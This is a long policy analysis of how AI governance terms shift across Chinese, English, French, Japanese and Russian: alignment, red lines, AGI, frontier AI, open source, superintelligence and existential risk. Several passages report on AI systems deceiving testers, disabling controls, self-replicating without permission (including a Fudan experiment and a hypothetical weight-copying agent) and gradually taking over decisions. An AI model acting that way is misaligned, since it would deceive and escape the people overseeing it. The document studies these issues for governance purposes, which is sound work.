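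Even when the language of a prompt changes a model's answers, the answers don't reliably reflect the values of that language's speakers. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) collected 840 answers from Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4. Naming the user's country moved all three towards collectivist values. Writing in the user's native language moved Claude further that way and Gemini in the opposite direction. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compared one model's moral judgments with international survey data and found that they varied by language without preserving the real differences between countries. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared models' moral ratings across nine language communities. The ratings diverged no more between languages on scenarios about institutions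 than on control scenarios.

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) is the largest study, covering 309,815 conversations from ordinary use of three Claude models in 20 languages. It controls for the task, the topic and users' expressed values. Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and most towards rigour in English and Russian. Two people who asked about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might therefore get different impressions of how good it was. Anthropic doesn't know what causes the differences or how many of them are desirable. The study's four scales capture only 15% of the variation, and The Decoder points out that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models studied, assigned the labels.

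None of these studies measured what people mean by "alignment" or *duiqi*, so they can't show that the word's meaning differs between languages. But they give negotiators a reason to ask which language a test was in. If two governments agreed on a pass mark of 80 on Xu's test, an American laboratory working in English would pass Mistral's model and a Chinese one working in Chinese would fail it. The two sides might then argue about values when they had only run the test in different languages.

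### Is alignment a kind of safety?

Some engineers object to treating alignment as safety. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that value alignment is a system requirement, which states what the people behind a system want it to do. Safety is about the harm the system might cause, even when it does exactly what they want.

Khlaaf's example is a self-driving car. A system requirement is that the car gets into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement is that it doesn't cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car could meet the system requirement every time and still cause crashes. Khlaaf concludes that even a developer with admirable values needs a risk assessment.

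Alignment researchers can reply that misalignment is itself a hazard. A misaligned model might deceive its testers or disable the controls meant to contain it, whereas a car doesn't try to get round its brakes. The company framework that separates value alignment from instruction alignment lists both as possible safeguards against a model escaping oversight and causing severe harm. Ji and colleagues also warn that the risks from failed alignment grow as systems become more capable.

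The reply justifies making alignment part of a safety assessment, but not a substitute for one. Khlaaf's definition of safety already covers failures that occur while a system is working toward what its developer intended, so the two positions are closer than they sound. Her criticism is strongest when the target itself is harmful. If a chatbot withholds information about a disease outbreak until officials announce it, the chatbot may be perfectly aligned with a regulator's target, and people could still fall ill as a result. Likewise, an American chatbot whose developer trained it to keep lonely users talking may meet that target perfectly and still harm them.

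## Red lines in Chinese administration and in international proposals

A red line specifies only what an AI system must never do, so governments that want models to have different values might still agree on a few. Chinese officials use hongxian (红线), the apparent equivalent of "red line", mainly for limits that the state itself sets, measures and enforces. Most international proposals do not yet have an authority to do this.

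### Farmland quotas and bottom lines

China's best-known hongxian (red line) protects farmland. The central government wants the country to keep at least 1.8 billion mu, or about 120 million hectares. It gives each province a share of the total, checks satellite images for illegal building and can discipline officials who allow farmland to be lost. Developers can still build on a field if they get permission and replacement land is farmed elsewhere, because the red line applies to the total rather than to individual fields.

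China's ecological conservation red lines, shengtai baohu hongxian (生态保护红线), are drawn on maps and enclose more than 30% of the country's land. Most development inside them is illegal, but the rules allow certain activities, including some farming by existing residents. A Chinese official who hears about a red line for AI may therefore expect a published limit, an agency in charge of it and a list of exceptions.

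Hongxian often appears together with dixian (底线, "bottom line"), the minimum that must always hold. In English, "the bottom line" usually means a company's profit or the main point of an argument, so the literal translation can confuse English speakers. Dixian siwei (底线思维, "bottom-line thinking") means planning for the worst case. China's 2021 ethical norms for AI include this phrase in a clause on preventing risks.

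Hongxian appears in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in 2025. The framework sets red lines for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" as early warnings. It is not government policy, but at Davos in January 2024 Premier Li Qiang also called for a red line in AI development.

Some Chinese experts prefer the term *dixian* ("bottom line") for international rules. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University argued in March 2024 for global bottom lines on dangers such as losing control of AI, similar to global civil aviation safety rules. Countries could then handle ordinary AI risks themselves.

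### Threats, bans and capabilities

The best-known diplomatic red line is President Barack Obama's 2012 warning to Syria not to use chemical weapons. People took it as a threat of force, and many criticised him when a chemical attack the next year brought no American strikes. Chinese leaders use hongxian this way too. In Lima in November 2024, Xi told Biden that Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system and its right to development were four red lines the United States must not challenge.

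In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao says the presidents' understanding on human control of nuclear weapons, reached at the same meeting, "drew a clear red line" for military AI. He can't mean a threat, because both sides accepted the line. It isn't much like the farmland quota either, because nobody checks compliance. Sun says that verification is difficult and trust is low.

Sun also calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic, and wants both countries to consider the possible benefits of using it there. His red lines would therefore protect particular decisions inside a system that uses AI. An American who took "a red line on nuclear AI" to mean no AI in the system would misunderstand him.

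A list of eight prohibited AI practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work, took effect in European Union law in February 2025. The law forbids what people do with AI, so a company may own a model that could score citizens as long as nobody uses it for that. For a large company, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The bans have exceptions. For example, police may scan faces in public in real time to find a missing person if national law allows it and they have authorisation.

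Many AI safety researchers want limits on the systems themselves, but they describe those limits in different ways. Zeng, Guan and colleagues propose red lines that constrain both advanced AI and the people and organisations behind it. Brian Tse, chief executive of Concordia AI, told the 2024 Seoul summit that red lines are "risks that may be intolerable to the international community". A risk is harder to test for than an action, because someone has to estimate how likely the harm is.

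### The Beijing statement in English and Chinese

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists from China and the West. Twenty-four experts signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) at the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024. They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs.

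The Chinese title, Beijing AI anquan guoji gongshi (北京AI安全国际共识), omits the words "red lines". Concordia AI translates it literally as "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus", which emphasizes agreement rather than the limits named in the English title. A sentence about the Cold War, given in both languages in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, also differs slightly. It uses "coordination" in English and hezuo (合作, "cooperation") in Chinese. Governments can coordinate by adopting compatible rules separately, but cooperation suggests that they work together.

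The five limits raise different translation problems. The Chinese terms in this table are standard equivalents, not quotations from the statement's Chinese version.

| Limit | What the English text rules out | Standard Chinese term | What could shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | A system able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance" | zizhu fuzhi (自主复制, "autonomous copying") | Little, although zizhu means "self-reliant" in industrial policy |
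| Power seeking | Actions that "unduly increase its power and influence" | quanli (权力, "power" or "authority") | Quanli suggests authority over people, while "power" can also include money or computing resources |
| Weapons | Substantially helping people to design weapons of mass destruction or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | dagui mo shashangxing wuqi (大规模杀伤性武器, "weapons of large-scale killing and wounding") | Very little, because both conventions have authentic Chinese texts |
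| Cyberattacks | A system able to carry out attacks autonomously that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | wangluo gongji (网络攻击, "network attack") | Little, but "serious" has no figure attached |
| Deception | A system able to "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about the other four limits | qipian (欺骗, "to deceive") | Qipian implies intent, while the English definition requires only a consistent misunderstanding |

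The differences within the English text matter more than most of these. Three of the limits prohibit having an ability, so a system could breach them without ever using that ability. The limit on power seeking covers only actions, and the one on weapons covers how much a system helps people. IDAIS blurs this distinction in its own summary, which describes a call to prohibit developing systems that "can" seek power.

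A Chinese press summary replaced the metaphor with another. Gu Yu (古雨, 2025), in *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家*, a report for the Chinese website of Global Times, described the statement as a call for the industry to put a jinguzhou (紧箍咒, "headband-tightening spell") on AI. In the novel *Journey to the West*, a monk uses this spell to control the unruly Monkey King. The image suits the control of a powerful creature, but Gu says the purpose is to prevent misuse, whereas several of the limits concern what AI might do by itself. Gu also assigns the task to the industry, while the scientists wanted governments to register powerful models and regulators to adopt "globally aligned requirements".

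### The Global Call and its deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* appeared in September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly. It urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people support it, including Yao and Xue, as do organisations such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu).

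The English text and the French version, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, differ on some important points:

| English | French | Literal meaning of the French |
|---|---|---|
| "an international agreement" | "un accord politique international" | an international political agreement |
| "build upon and enforce existing global frameworks" | "s'appuyer sur les cadres juridiques mondiaux existants", "tout en les renforçant" | build on existing global legal frameworks while strengthening them |
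| AI providers "accountable to shared thresholds" | AI developers "soumis à des règles communes" | subject to common rules |

Diplomats often call an agreement "political" when it isn't legally binding, so governments could meet the deadline as worded in French with a joint declaration. The English wording leaves open whether they need a treaty. A Chinese translator would face a similar choice for "agreement", between xieyi (协议, "agreement") and the softer gongshi (共识, "consensus"). "Enforce" and *renforcer* look related, but the first means making people obey a rule and the second means making the rule stronger. A threshold also implies that somebody measures something, while a common rule doesn't have to.

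The campaign doesn't endorse a particular list of limits. The organisers' notes published with the *Appel mondial* define red lines as prohibitions on things too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances", but several of the examples depend on circumstances. The organisers would ban self-replication only if it happened without human authorisation, and lethal autonomous weapons only if they lacked meaningful human control.

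By 5 December 2026, governments hadn't reached the agreement on red lines. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reported that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still asking for one in September. At the Security Council later that month, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that international dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance". NYU CIC's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the American and Chinese positions at that meeting as opposite.

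In September, more than 27 heads of state and government signed a statement that AI should remain under human control. The Call's organisers welcomed it in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), but still asked governments to open negotiations on verified thresholds.

In November, six countries and ten AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but neither the United States nor China did. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). Even if governments do what he asks, they could miss the Call's deadline by almost 11 months.

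### What "no autonomous replication" would require

Suppose a company runs 100 tests of a coding agent in an isolated environment. In three, the agent copies its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) to a second server and starts running there without permission. Whether this crosses a red line, and what happens next, depends on the kind of red line.

| | Administrative limit, on the Chinese model | International ban |
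|---|---|---|
| Who sets it | A national regulator chooses a standard test and a pass mark, such as no more than one success in 100, and can revise both | Governments negotiate a definition and need each other's consent to change it |
| Who measures | The company files its results, and the regulator repeats some of the tests | International inspectors need access to models in other countries |
| Who punishes | The regulator fines the company or stops the launch | Other governments act against the country, for instance by closing their markets |
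| Three successes in 100 | The company restricts the agent's access to its weights and takes the test again | A breach if the ban covers the ability, but one that governments may dispute |

At present the developers do all three jobs. As AI Safety Connect puts it, companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits".

The administrative version is easier to enforce because the regulator can tolerate a small failure rate and fix the problem through access controls. A ban on systems that are "able to" copy themselves is much stricter. In December 2024, Pan Xudong and colleagues at Fudan University reported that one model from Meta and one from Alibaba had copied themselves in 50% and 90% of trials, respectively. The researchers had told the models to do this and given them the necessary tools, so the result shows an ability to self-copy, not an escape. Anyone could download the two models,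 so a literal ban would have required governments to withdraw them with no practical way to recover existing copies. China would have reason to resist such a ban, since its companies release many of the best downloadable models.

The required human involvement also differs. The Beijing statement requires human "approval and assistance", while the Call's sample limit requires only "explicit human authorization". If an engineer approves a training run and AI agents then build a better model without human help, the company complies with the Call's limit but breaches the Beijing statement. This is a realistic possibility now that AI does a growing share of the leading companies' research.

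### Whether the shared phrase helps

The Call's organisers think red lines are feasible because rival governments can agree on them as a "lowest common denominator". They report that the same six areas of risk, including loss of control, cyberattacks and children's safety, came up independently at each of their workshops. This is rather weak evidence, because people who attend a workshop on red lines probably already want some.

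The Beijing statement is better evidence. Concordia AI points out that Zhang Peng of Zhipu and Li Hang of ByteDance signed it although neither had previously expressed major concern about the risks of the most advanced AI. According to IDAIS, Chinese officials also responded enthusiastically. The familiar word hongxian may have helped, but the Chinese title doesn't use it, which suggests that the signatories could have agreed without it. Zhang's and Li's signatures also didn't commit their companies to any safety measures.

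The phrase does obscure a disagreement about enforcement, even between the two documents. The Beijing signatories wanted international auditors to check whether each country's regulations met a global standard. The Call's organisers suggest an international body that could verify the AI systems themselves, from any company or country. A government might let foreigners read its regulations but not test its best models. By July 2025, IDAIS had moved closer to the Call by proposing "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate standards and verification.

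Agreeing on a prohibition can settle little. The Call's organisers cite UNESCO's 2021 recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance as an existing red line. All 193 member states, including China, adopted it, but it isn't binding, and China still operates one of the world's largest camera networks.

Negotiators could still expose such disagreements earlier by writing down, next to each red line, who runs the test and what happens if a system fails it. For autonomous replication, they would learn before signing whether they were agreeing to foreign inspections.

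## Translating AGI, general-purpose AI, frontier AI and open source

Any limit or test must describe the systems it applies to. Policymakers usually use an existing category, such as "general-purpose AI", "frontier AI" or "open source". These categories cover different systems in different languages, so a rule can apply to more or fewer systems after translation.

| English | Chinese | French | Japanese | Russian |
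|---|---|---|---|---|
| artificial general intelligence | tongyong rengong zhineng (通用人工智能) | intelligence artificielle générale | hanyō jinkō chinō (汎用人工知能) | universalnyi (silnyi) iskusstvennyi intellekt (универсальный (сильный) искусственный интеллект) |
| general-purpose AI | tongyong rengong zhineng (通用人工智能) | IA à usage général | hanyō AI (汎用AI) | II obshchego naznacheniya (ИИ общего назначения) |
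| frontier AI | qianyan rengong zhineng (前沿人工智能) | IA de pointe | furontia AI (フロンティアAI) | peredovoi II (передовой ИИ) |
| open source | kaiyuan (开源) | open source, libre et ouvert | ōpun sōsu (オープンソース) | otkrytyi iskhodnyi kod (открытый исходный код) |
| superintelligence | chaoji zhineng (超级智能) | superintelligence | chōchinō (超知能) | sverkhintellekt (сверхинтеллект) |

Some of these translations are official. *IA à usage général* and *libre et ouvert* come from the French text of the EU AI Act, and the Russian for AGI, literally "universal (strong) artificial intelligence", comes from Russia's 2019 national AI strategy. The rest are in common use, and other versions exist.

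### AGI or general-purpose AI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a future system that could match people at almost any mental task. General-purpose AI means systems that can do many different tasks, including today's chatbots. Chinese ordinarily uses the same term for both, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能, "general-use artificial intelligence"). Japanese has much the same problem, because *hanyō* also means "general-use".

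The best-known case dates from 28 April 2023, when the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, met to discuss the economy. According to the official summary, the leaders wanted officials to take the development of tongyong rengong zhineng seriously, create an ecosystem for innovation and guard against risks. Translators can render the term as "AGI" or "general-purpose AI". Readers of the first translation will conclude that China's leaders had decided to pursue human-level machines, while readers of the second will conclude that they wanted China to catch up with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released five months earlier.

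The economic setting supports the more modest reading, as does most of what followed. A month later, Beijing's city government published measures to promote tongyong rengong zhineng, which mainly concerned computing power, training data, large models and uses in fields such as medicine and finance. But the city also wanted researchers to explore new paths to tongyong rengong zhineng, including robots that learn by acting in the physical world and computing modelled on the brain. That makes more sense if the goal is AGI. The Politburo may not have chosen between the two meanings, since the Chinese phrase covers both.

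The ambiguity affects a recent argument about whether China is pursuing AGI. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University compares the American and Chinese routes to AGI. On the American route, which Lu calls "model-centric", a few large companies concentrate money and computing power on ever more capable models, with AGI as the goal. This can produce quick breakthroughs but leaves little room to adjust if the main technique stalls. On what Lu calls the "general-purpose infrastructure path", China spreads computing networks, data and applications through the economy and treats AGI as a basic capability to build into national development. Lu thinks this route is more stable but harder to coordinate, and that its breakthroughs are harder to predict.

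Chinese policy gives Lu some support. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) sets adoption targets for smart devices and AI agents of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The targets include no date for a human-level system.

Lu goes further and writes that China's strategic documents "do not explicitly employ the concept of AGI". Whether that is true depends on how one translates the Politburo's phrase, which Lu doesn't discuss. If the phrase means general-purpose AI, it doesn't contradict the claim. If it means AGI, China's leaders endorsed the concept in 2023, and Lu could defend the claim only by not counting a meeting summary as a strategic document.

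Lu also reads American documents more generously than Chinese ones. Lu dates the US groundwork for AGI to a 2016 White House report, although the officials who wrote it thought general AI was at least decades away. By that standard, the Politburo's phrase would surely count as groundwork too.

In the Chinese edition of the collection, Lu avoids the ambiguous term by writing "AGI" in Latin letters. The English translators brought some of the ambiguity back by describing AGI as "a general-purpose intelligent system", so a reader who had learned to distinguish AGI from general-purpose AI would find one defined in terms of the other. They also translated the same Chinese word, tongyong, as "general" when it described American models and "general-purpose" when it described Chinese infrastructure.

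Adding the English abbreviation is probably the simplest way to resolve the ambiguity. Tsinghua CISS did this in September 2026 in its Chinese translation of an article by Xiao Qian, where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says humanity is getting closer to tongyong rengong zhineng "(AGI)". Xiao also notes that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai have recently spoken about it in public. The translation has no abbreviation there, but AGI is the natural reading in context. So leading Chinese developers talk about AGI, however one interprets the state's documents.

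The problem also arises when the EU AI Act is translated into Chinese. Chinese isn't an official EU language, so all Chinese versions are unofficial. Translators commonly render the Act's "general-purpose AI models" as tongyong rengong zhineng moxing (通用人工智能模型), which could equally mean "AGI models". Some use tongyong mudi (通用目的, "general purpose") instead, which is clumsier but much clearer.

The choice of translation can change which companies think the EU AI Act applies to them. Under the Act, the developer of a general-purpose model generally has to prepare technical documentation and publish a summary of the content used for training. A Chinese company that took "general-purpose" to mean AGI would assume that these duties applied to future systems, when they apply to the chatbot model it already sells in Europe. Its lawyers would discover the mistake as soon as they read the Act's definition,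 but a manager who knew the rule only from a Chinese headline might not.

The International AI Safety Report is harder to translate because it refers to both general-purpose AI and artificial general intelligence. In the 2025 edition, Bengio and colleagues warn readers not to confuse the two, but the usual Chinese term for each is tongyong rengong zhineng. A translator has to add the English or make up a distinction, for instance with tongyongxing (通用型, "general-use type").

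### A frontier that moves

In English-language policy, "frontier AI" means roughly the most capable models in existence, so the boundary moves whenever someone builds a better one. The companies that signed safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit defined it as general-purpose AI that can "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Legislators tend to prefer a numerical threshold. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, applies to models trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A fixed threshold is easier to check, but lawmakers have to revise it as training methods change.

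The US federal government has chosen a boundary for frontier AI that outsiders can't check. A June 2026 executive order created a category of "covered frontier models", which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes as an expansion of voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing. According to Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency will use a secret benchmark to decide which models qualify. Developers who take part can ask whether a model in development is likely to qualify. Even an accurate translation of the term wouldn't let a Chinese company determine whether its own model would count, and an American company is in much the same position.

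The standard Chinese translation of "frontier" is qianyan (前沿, "front edge"), a word that was common in science policy long before concerns about frontier AI arose. The Chinese government's Five-Year Plan for 2021 to 2025 lists seven qianyan fields of science and technology, including AI, quantum information, brain science, and the exploration of space, the deep sea and the poles. In this usage, qianyan covers all of AI, including systems that read number plates in car parks.

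Translating into English also causes problems. In Lu's account of American policy, qianyan moxing (前沿模型, "front-edge models") appears in two consecutive sentences, and the English translators wrote "cutting-edge models" in one and "frontier models" in the other. An English-speaking policy analyst could easily take these for two categories, since only "frontier model" now has a legal meaning in parts of the United States. The French term *de pointe* is similarly imprecise because it can describe any leading-edge technology, from surgical robots to fighter jets.

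Chinese safety researchers do use qianyan in the narrower English sense of "frontier". The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI use it in the Chinese title of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which covers severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models. A translator therefore has to know whether the writer is a safety researcher or a science official.

The difference between "frontier" and qianyan could change which models the Seoul commitments cover. Zhipu was among the companies that promised to assess the risks of their frontier models. If a company's best model is six months behind the leaders, a strict reading of the English definition would exclude it, because it doesn't match the most advanced models. But an ordinary Chinese reader would readily call a company's newest large model qianyan and expect the company to test it, so the Chinese wording would be stricter.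 It could also be too broad, because a small but inventive weather-forecasting model might be qianyan too, and such a model doesn't need to be tested for whether it could help someone make biological weapons.

### Open source and open weights

A program is open source if anyone may read its source code, use it, change it and share the result. This definition is harder to apply to AI models because a model consists of more than code. It also has weights, the numbers it acquires in training, which depend on the training data and how that data was prepared. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so others can run and modify it, but may keep everything else secret. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, decided in 2024 that an AI system also needs published code and detailed information about its training data to count as open source.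 Most models that companies call "open source" do not meet this definition.

Chinese has a separate term for open weights, kaifang quanzhong (开放权重), but many writers use kaiyuan (开源, "open source") for either. Kaiyuan is also a verb, and a writer can make it precise by adding an object. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it said in its Chinese announcement that it was "open-sourcing the model weights", in a literal translation. In its English announcement on social media, it advertised a "fully open-source model". The Chinese was more accurate, because DeepSeek had published the weights under a very permissive licence but had not published the training data.

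State policy uses kaiyuan more broadly than DeepSeek did. In a passage on open-source communities, the 2021 to 2025 Five-Year Plan encourages companies to open up source code, hardware designs and application services. The State Council's "AI+" policy, in a translation published by CSET, covers models, tools and datasets in its section on the "open-source ecosystem". It also calls for universities to give students course credit for open-source contributions and to recognise those of their staff. The policy describes open source as a way of working together, so the State Council did not need to decide whether a model with secret training data counts as open source.

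China's binding rules for chatbots, the 2023 measures on generative AI, apply to companies that offer a service to the public, whether or not their models are called "open source." A company that has published its model's weights still has to comply when it runs a public chatbot.

For some risks, the distinction between open source and open weights hardly matters. Sheehan and Singer use the two terms interchangeably when they discuss version 2.0 of TC260's risk framework. TC260 warned that defects in an open model could spread to everything people build on it, and that criminals could more easily train "malicious models". Both dangers exist as soon as the weights are public. The distinction matters much more when an outside expert wants to find out whether a developer trained a model on virology papers, because the expert can't reliably tell from the weights alone.

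The distinction may soon have legal consequences in China. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Suppose a Chinese company has published a model's weights and wants to send its unpublished training code to a partner in Singapore. The partner may assume the code is exempt if "open source" describes the whole model, but the code may need a licence if the term covers only the parts the company has released. The second reading is more natural for an exemption about public technology, but an English summary that says "open-source AI is exempt" would not make clear which reading applies.

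The EU avoided some of this problem by listing what developers must publish. Its AI Act exempts some open-source developers from certain duties, including the technical documentation, unless their models pose a systemic risk. The French text uses *licence libre et ouverte* ("free and open licence"), which leaves out "source". This does little harm because the Act also requires the developer to publish the weights, the model's architecture and information on its use. Chinese and American negotiators could also list what must be published, without agreeing on what "open source" means.

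### Superintelligence as an official name

President Trump chose "super intelligence" as the American government's name for AI in September 2026, after asking his social media followers to vote between that and "superior intelligence". It won 65% of the more than 50,000 votes, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). His subsequent order gave the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new legal definition for Congress.

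The new name was already in use in the talks with China by then, but China kept its own name for them, Zhong-Mei rengong zhineng duihua (中美人工智能对话, "China-US artificial intelligence dialogue"). A commentary by China Economic Net on 1 October used the Chinese name and praised the dialogue at length without mentioning the American name.

News reports differed on whether China had agreed to the change. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* attributed the claim of an agreement to the White House, while Stan's (2026) *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* presented it as fact. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's reply that it respected the American choice of term would have surprised readers of Stan's report.

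The Chinese word for "term" in that reply is tifa (提法, "way of putting it"), as quoted in Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國外交部：尊重美方“超級智能”提法* (2026). In Chinese politics, a tifa is often a set phrase that an authority has approved and expects others to repeat. The unofficial translation, "formulation", is therefore closer than Xinhua's official "choice of the term". Respecting another government's tifa arguably means treating it as that government's slogan, with no obligation to use it.

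The ministry's reply was only three sentences long and carefully worded, but the rest of it changed slightly in translation. In Chinese, gefang (各方, "all parties") can hold further discussions and seek consensus as the technology develops. Xinhua's English version has "parties", but its Arabic version has "the two parties", which limits the invitation to Washington and Beijing. The Russian state agency RIA Novosti kept "all sides" but wrote in its headline that they "must" seek consensus, although its own summary has "can". These differences are unlikely to cause a diplomatic incident.

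Languages also differ in how well they can separate Trump's term from the researchers' one. English can distinguish them with a space and capital letters. Chinese has neither, so chaoji zhineng is used for both, and the Hong Kong agency could only put quotation marks around it. Japanese can separate them more clearly, because it can spell out the American label by sound. People's Daily's Japanese edition did this with sūpāinterijensu (スーパーインテリジェンス), which leaves the established word chōchinō for machines that are more intelligent than people. Xinhua's Arabic term, al-dhaka al-fa'iq (الذكاء الفائق), could translate either of the names in Trump's poll.

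The difference matters most when someone proposes a ban. In early December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He clearly meant systems far more capable than people, and Congress doesn't have to follow the president's vocabulary. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, expects it to keep "SI" for models that are close to that level. But "Super Intelligence" has inherited the legal definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations towards goals people have set. A Chinese reader who saw chaoji zhineng in a report on Sanders and looked it up in US government documents would find a definition under which his ban would cover even spam filters.

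## Words for catastrophic, existential and extinction risk

Most people who want to ban superintelligence fear that it could kill everyone or permanently take control away from people. In English they usually call this an existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the phrase its standard meaning in 2002. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* uses much the same wording, defining an existential catastrophe as one that "permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential", for example by causing extinction.

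Extinction is the clearest case of an existential catastrophe, but not the only one. If a dictator or an AI system took control of the world and people could never regain it, that would also be an existential catastrophe, even if everyone lived comfortably. A war that killed two billion people would not be existential if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

### Thresholds from nuclear planning

The American experts in the dialogue with Tsinghua CISS define catastrophic and existential risk with numerical thresholds. In the Brookings glossary, a catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would "permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population" or make at least half of the nation's infrastructure or livable environment unusable. An existential risk is defined by the same thresholds, applied to the whole world. The damage to infrastructure has to be immediate but "not necessarily" permanent.

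Twenty percent of the population is about 68 million people in the United States, 280 million in China and 1.66 billion worldwide. If all 1.66 billion died, about 6.6 billion people would be left, roughly as many as were alive in 2006. Permanent injury also counts, so the event doesn't have to kill anyone.

The two definitions therefore classify some disasters very differently:

| Event | Brookings glossary | Philosophical definition |
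|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack disables more than half of the world's infrastructure for a week | Existential | Not existential, if people repair it |
| A pandemic leaves 1.7 billion people with lifelong lung damage | Existential | Not existential, if society recovers |
| A disease kills everyone in one country of 1.4 billion people | Catastrophic, because that is only 17% of humanity | Not existential, if the rest of the world recovers |
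| AI systems gradually and permanently take over all important decisions, with nobody hurt and the power still on | Neither | Existential |
| Everyone dies | Existential | Existential |

The fourth row shows what is probably the most serious problem for a glossary about AI. The Brookings entry for existential risk leaves out a slow loss of human influence, which many researchers worry about.

The thresholds come from American defence planning in the 1960s. Brookings' footnotes for both entries cite *How Much Is Enough?*, a book on that planning by Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, judged that the ability to destroy 20 to 25% of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry would deter Moscow from a nuclear attack. He was estimating how much destruction a government would find unacceptable, not whether humanity could recover.

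Some Chinese scholars would object to any borrowing from nuclear planning. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy"), argue that comparing AI with nuclear technology ignores real differences in how the two technologies work and affect the world. They add that a Cold War frame leaves out everyone except the two leading powers. Their first criticism applies fairly well to the Brookings thresholds, which they don't discuss.

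Numerical thresholds have the advantage that experts can estimate how many people a pandemic would injure, whereas nobody can measure humanity's potential. An event that permanently harmed 1.66 billion people would also justify emergency talks, whatever anyone called it. But people may compare probabilities without comparing definitions. Two experts who put existential risk at 10% and 1% may agree completely about the future if the first counts week-long blackouts and the second counts only extinction.

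The American and Chinese teams proposed 20 risk-related terms in Munich in February 2025, and each team defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The glossary came out a week after the American entries. The 20% and 50% thresholds come from the American experts alone, so a negotiator shouldn't cite them as agreed by both sides.

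These terms aren't standard in English either. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets the threshold for a "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Brookings threshold for the United States is over a million times higher in people harmed. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) departs from the glossary's meaning by describing existential risks as "spanning from loss of control to extinction". CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024) calls the English-language debate about severe AI hazards "often confusing".

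### Five Chinese candidates

Chinese has no single settled equivalent for "existential risk". A translator can choose among at least five terms, though some of them match other English phrases better:

| Chinese term | Literal gloss | What it suggests | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| shengcun fengxian (生存风险) | "survival risk" | A threat to staying alive | Shengcun also means subsistence |
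| cunzai fengxian (存在风险) | "existence risk" | Something philosophical | It can read as "there are risks" |
| miejue fengxian (灭绝风险) | "extinction risk" | Nobody survives | It leaves out permanent loss of control |
| zainanxing fengxian (灾难性风险) | "disaster-type risk" | A very large disaster | It gives no idea of how large |
| jiduan fengxian (极端风险) | "extreme risk" | The far end of a scale | It doesn't specify the harm |

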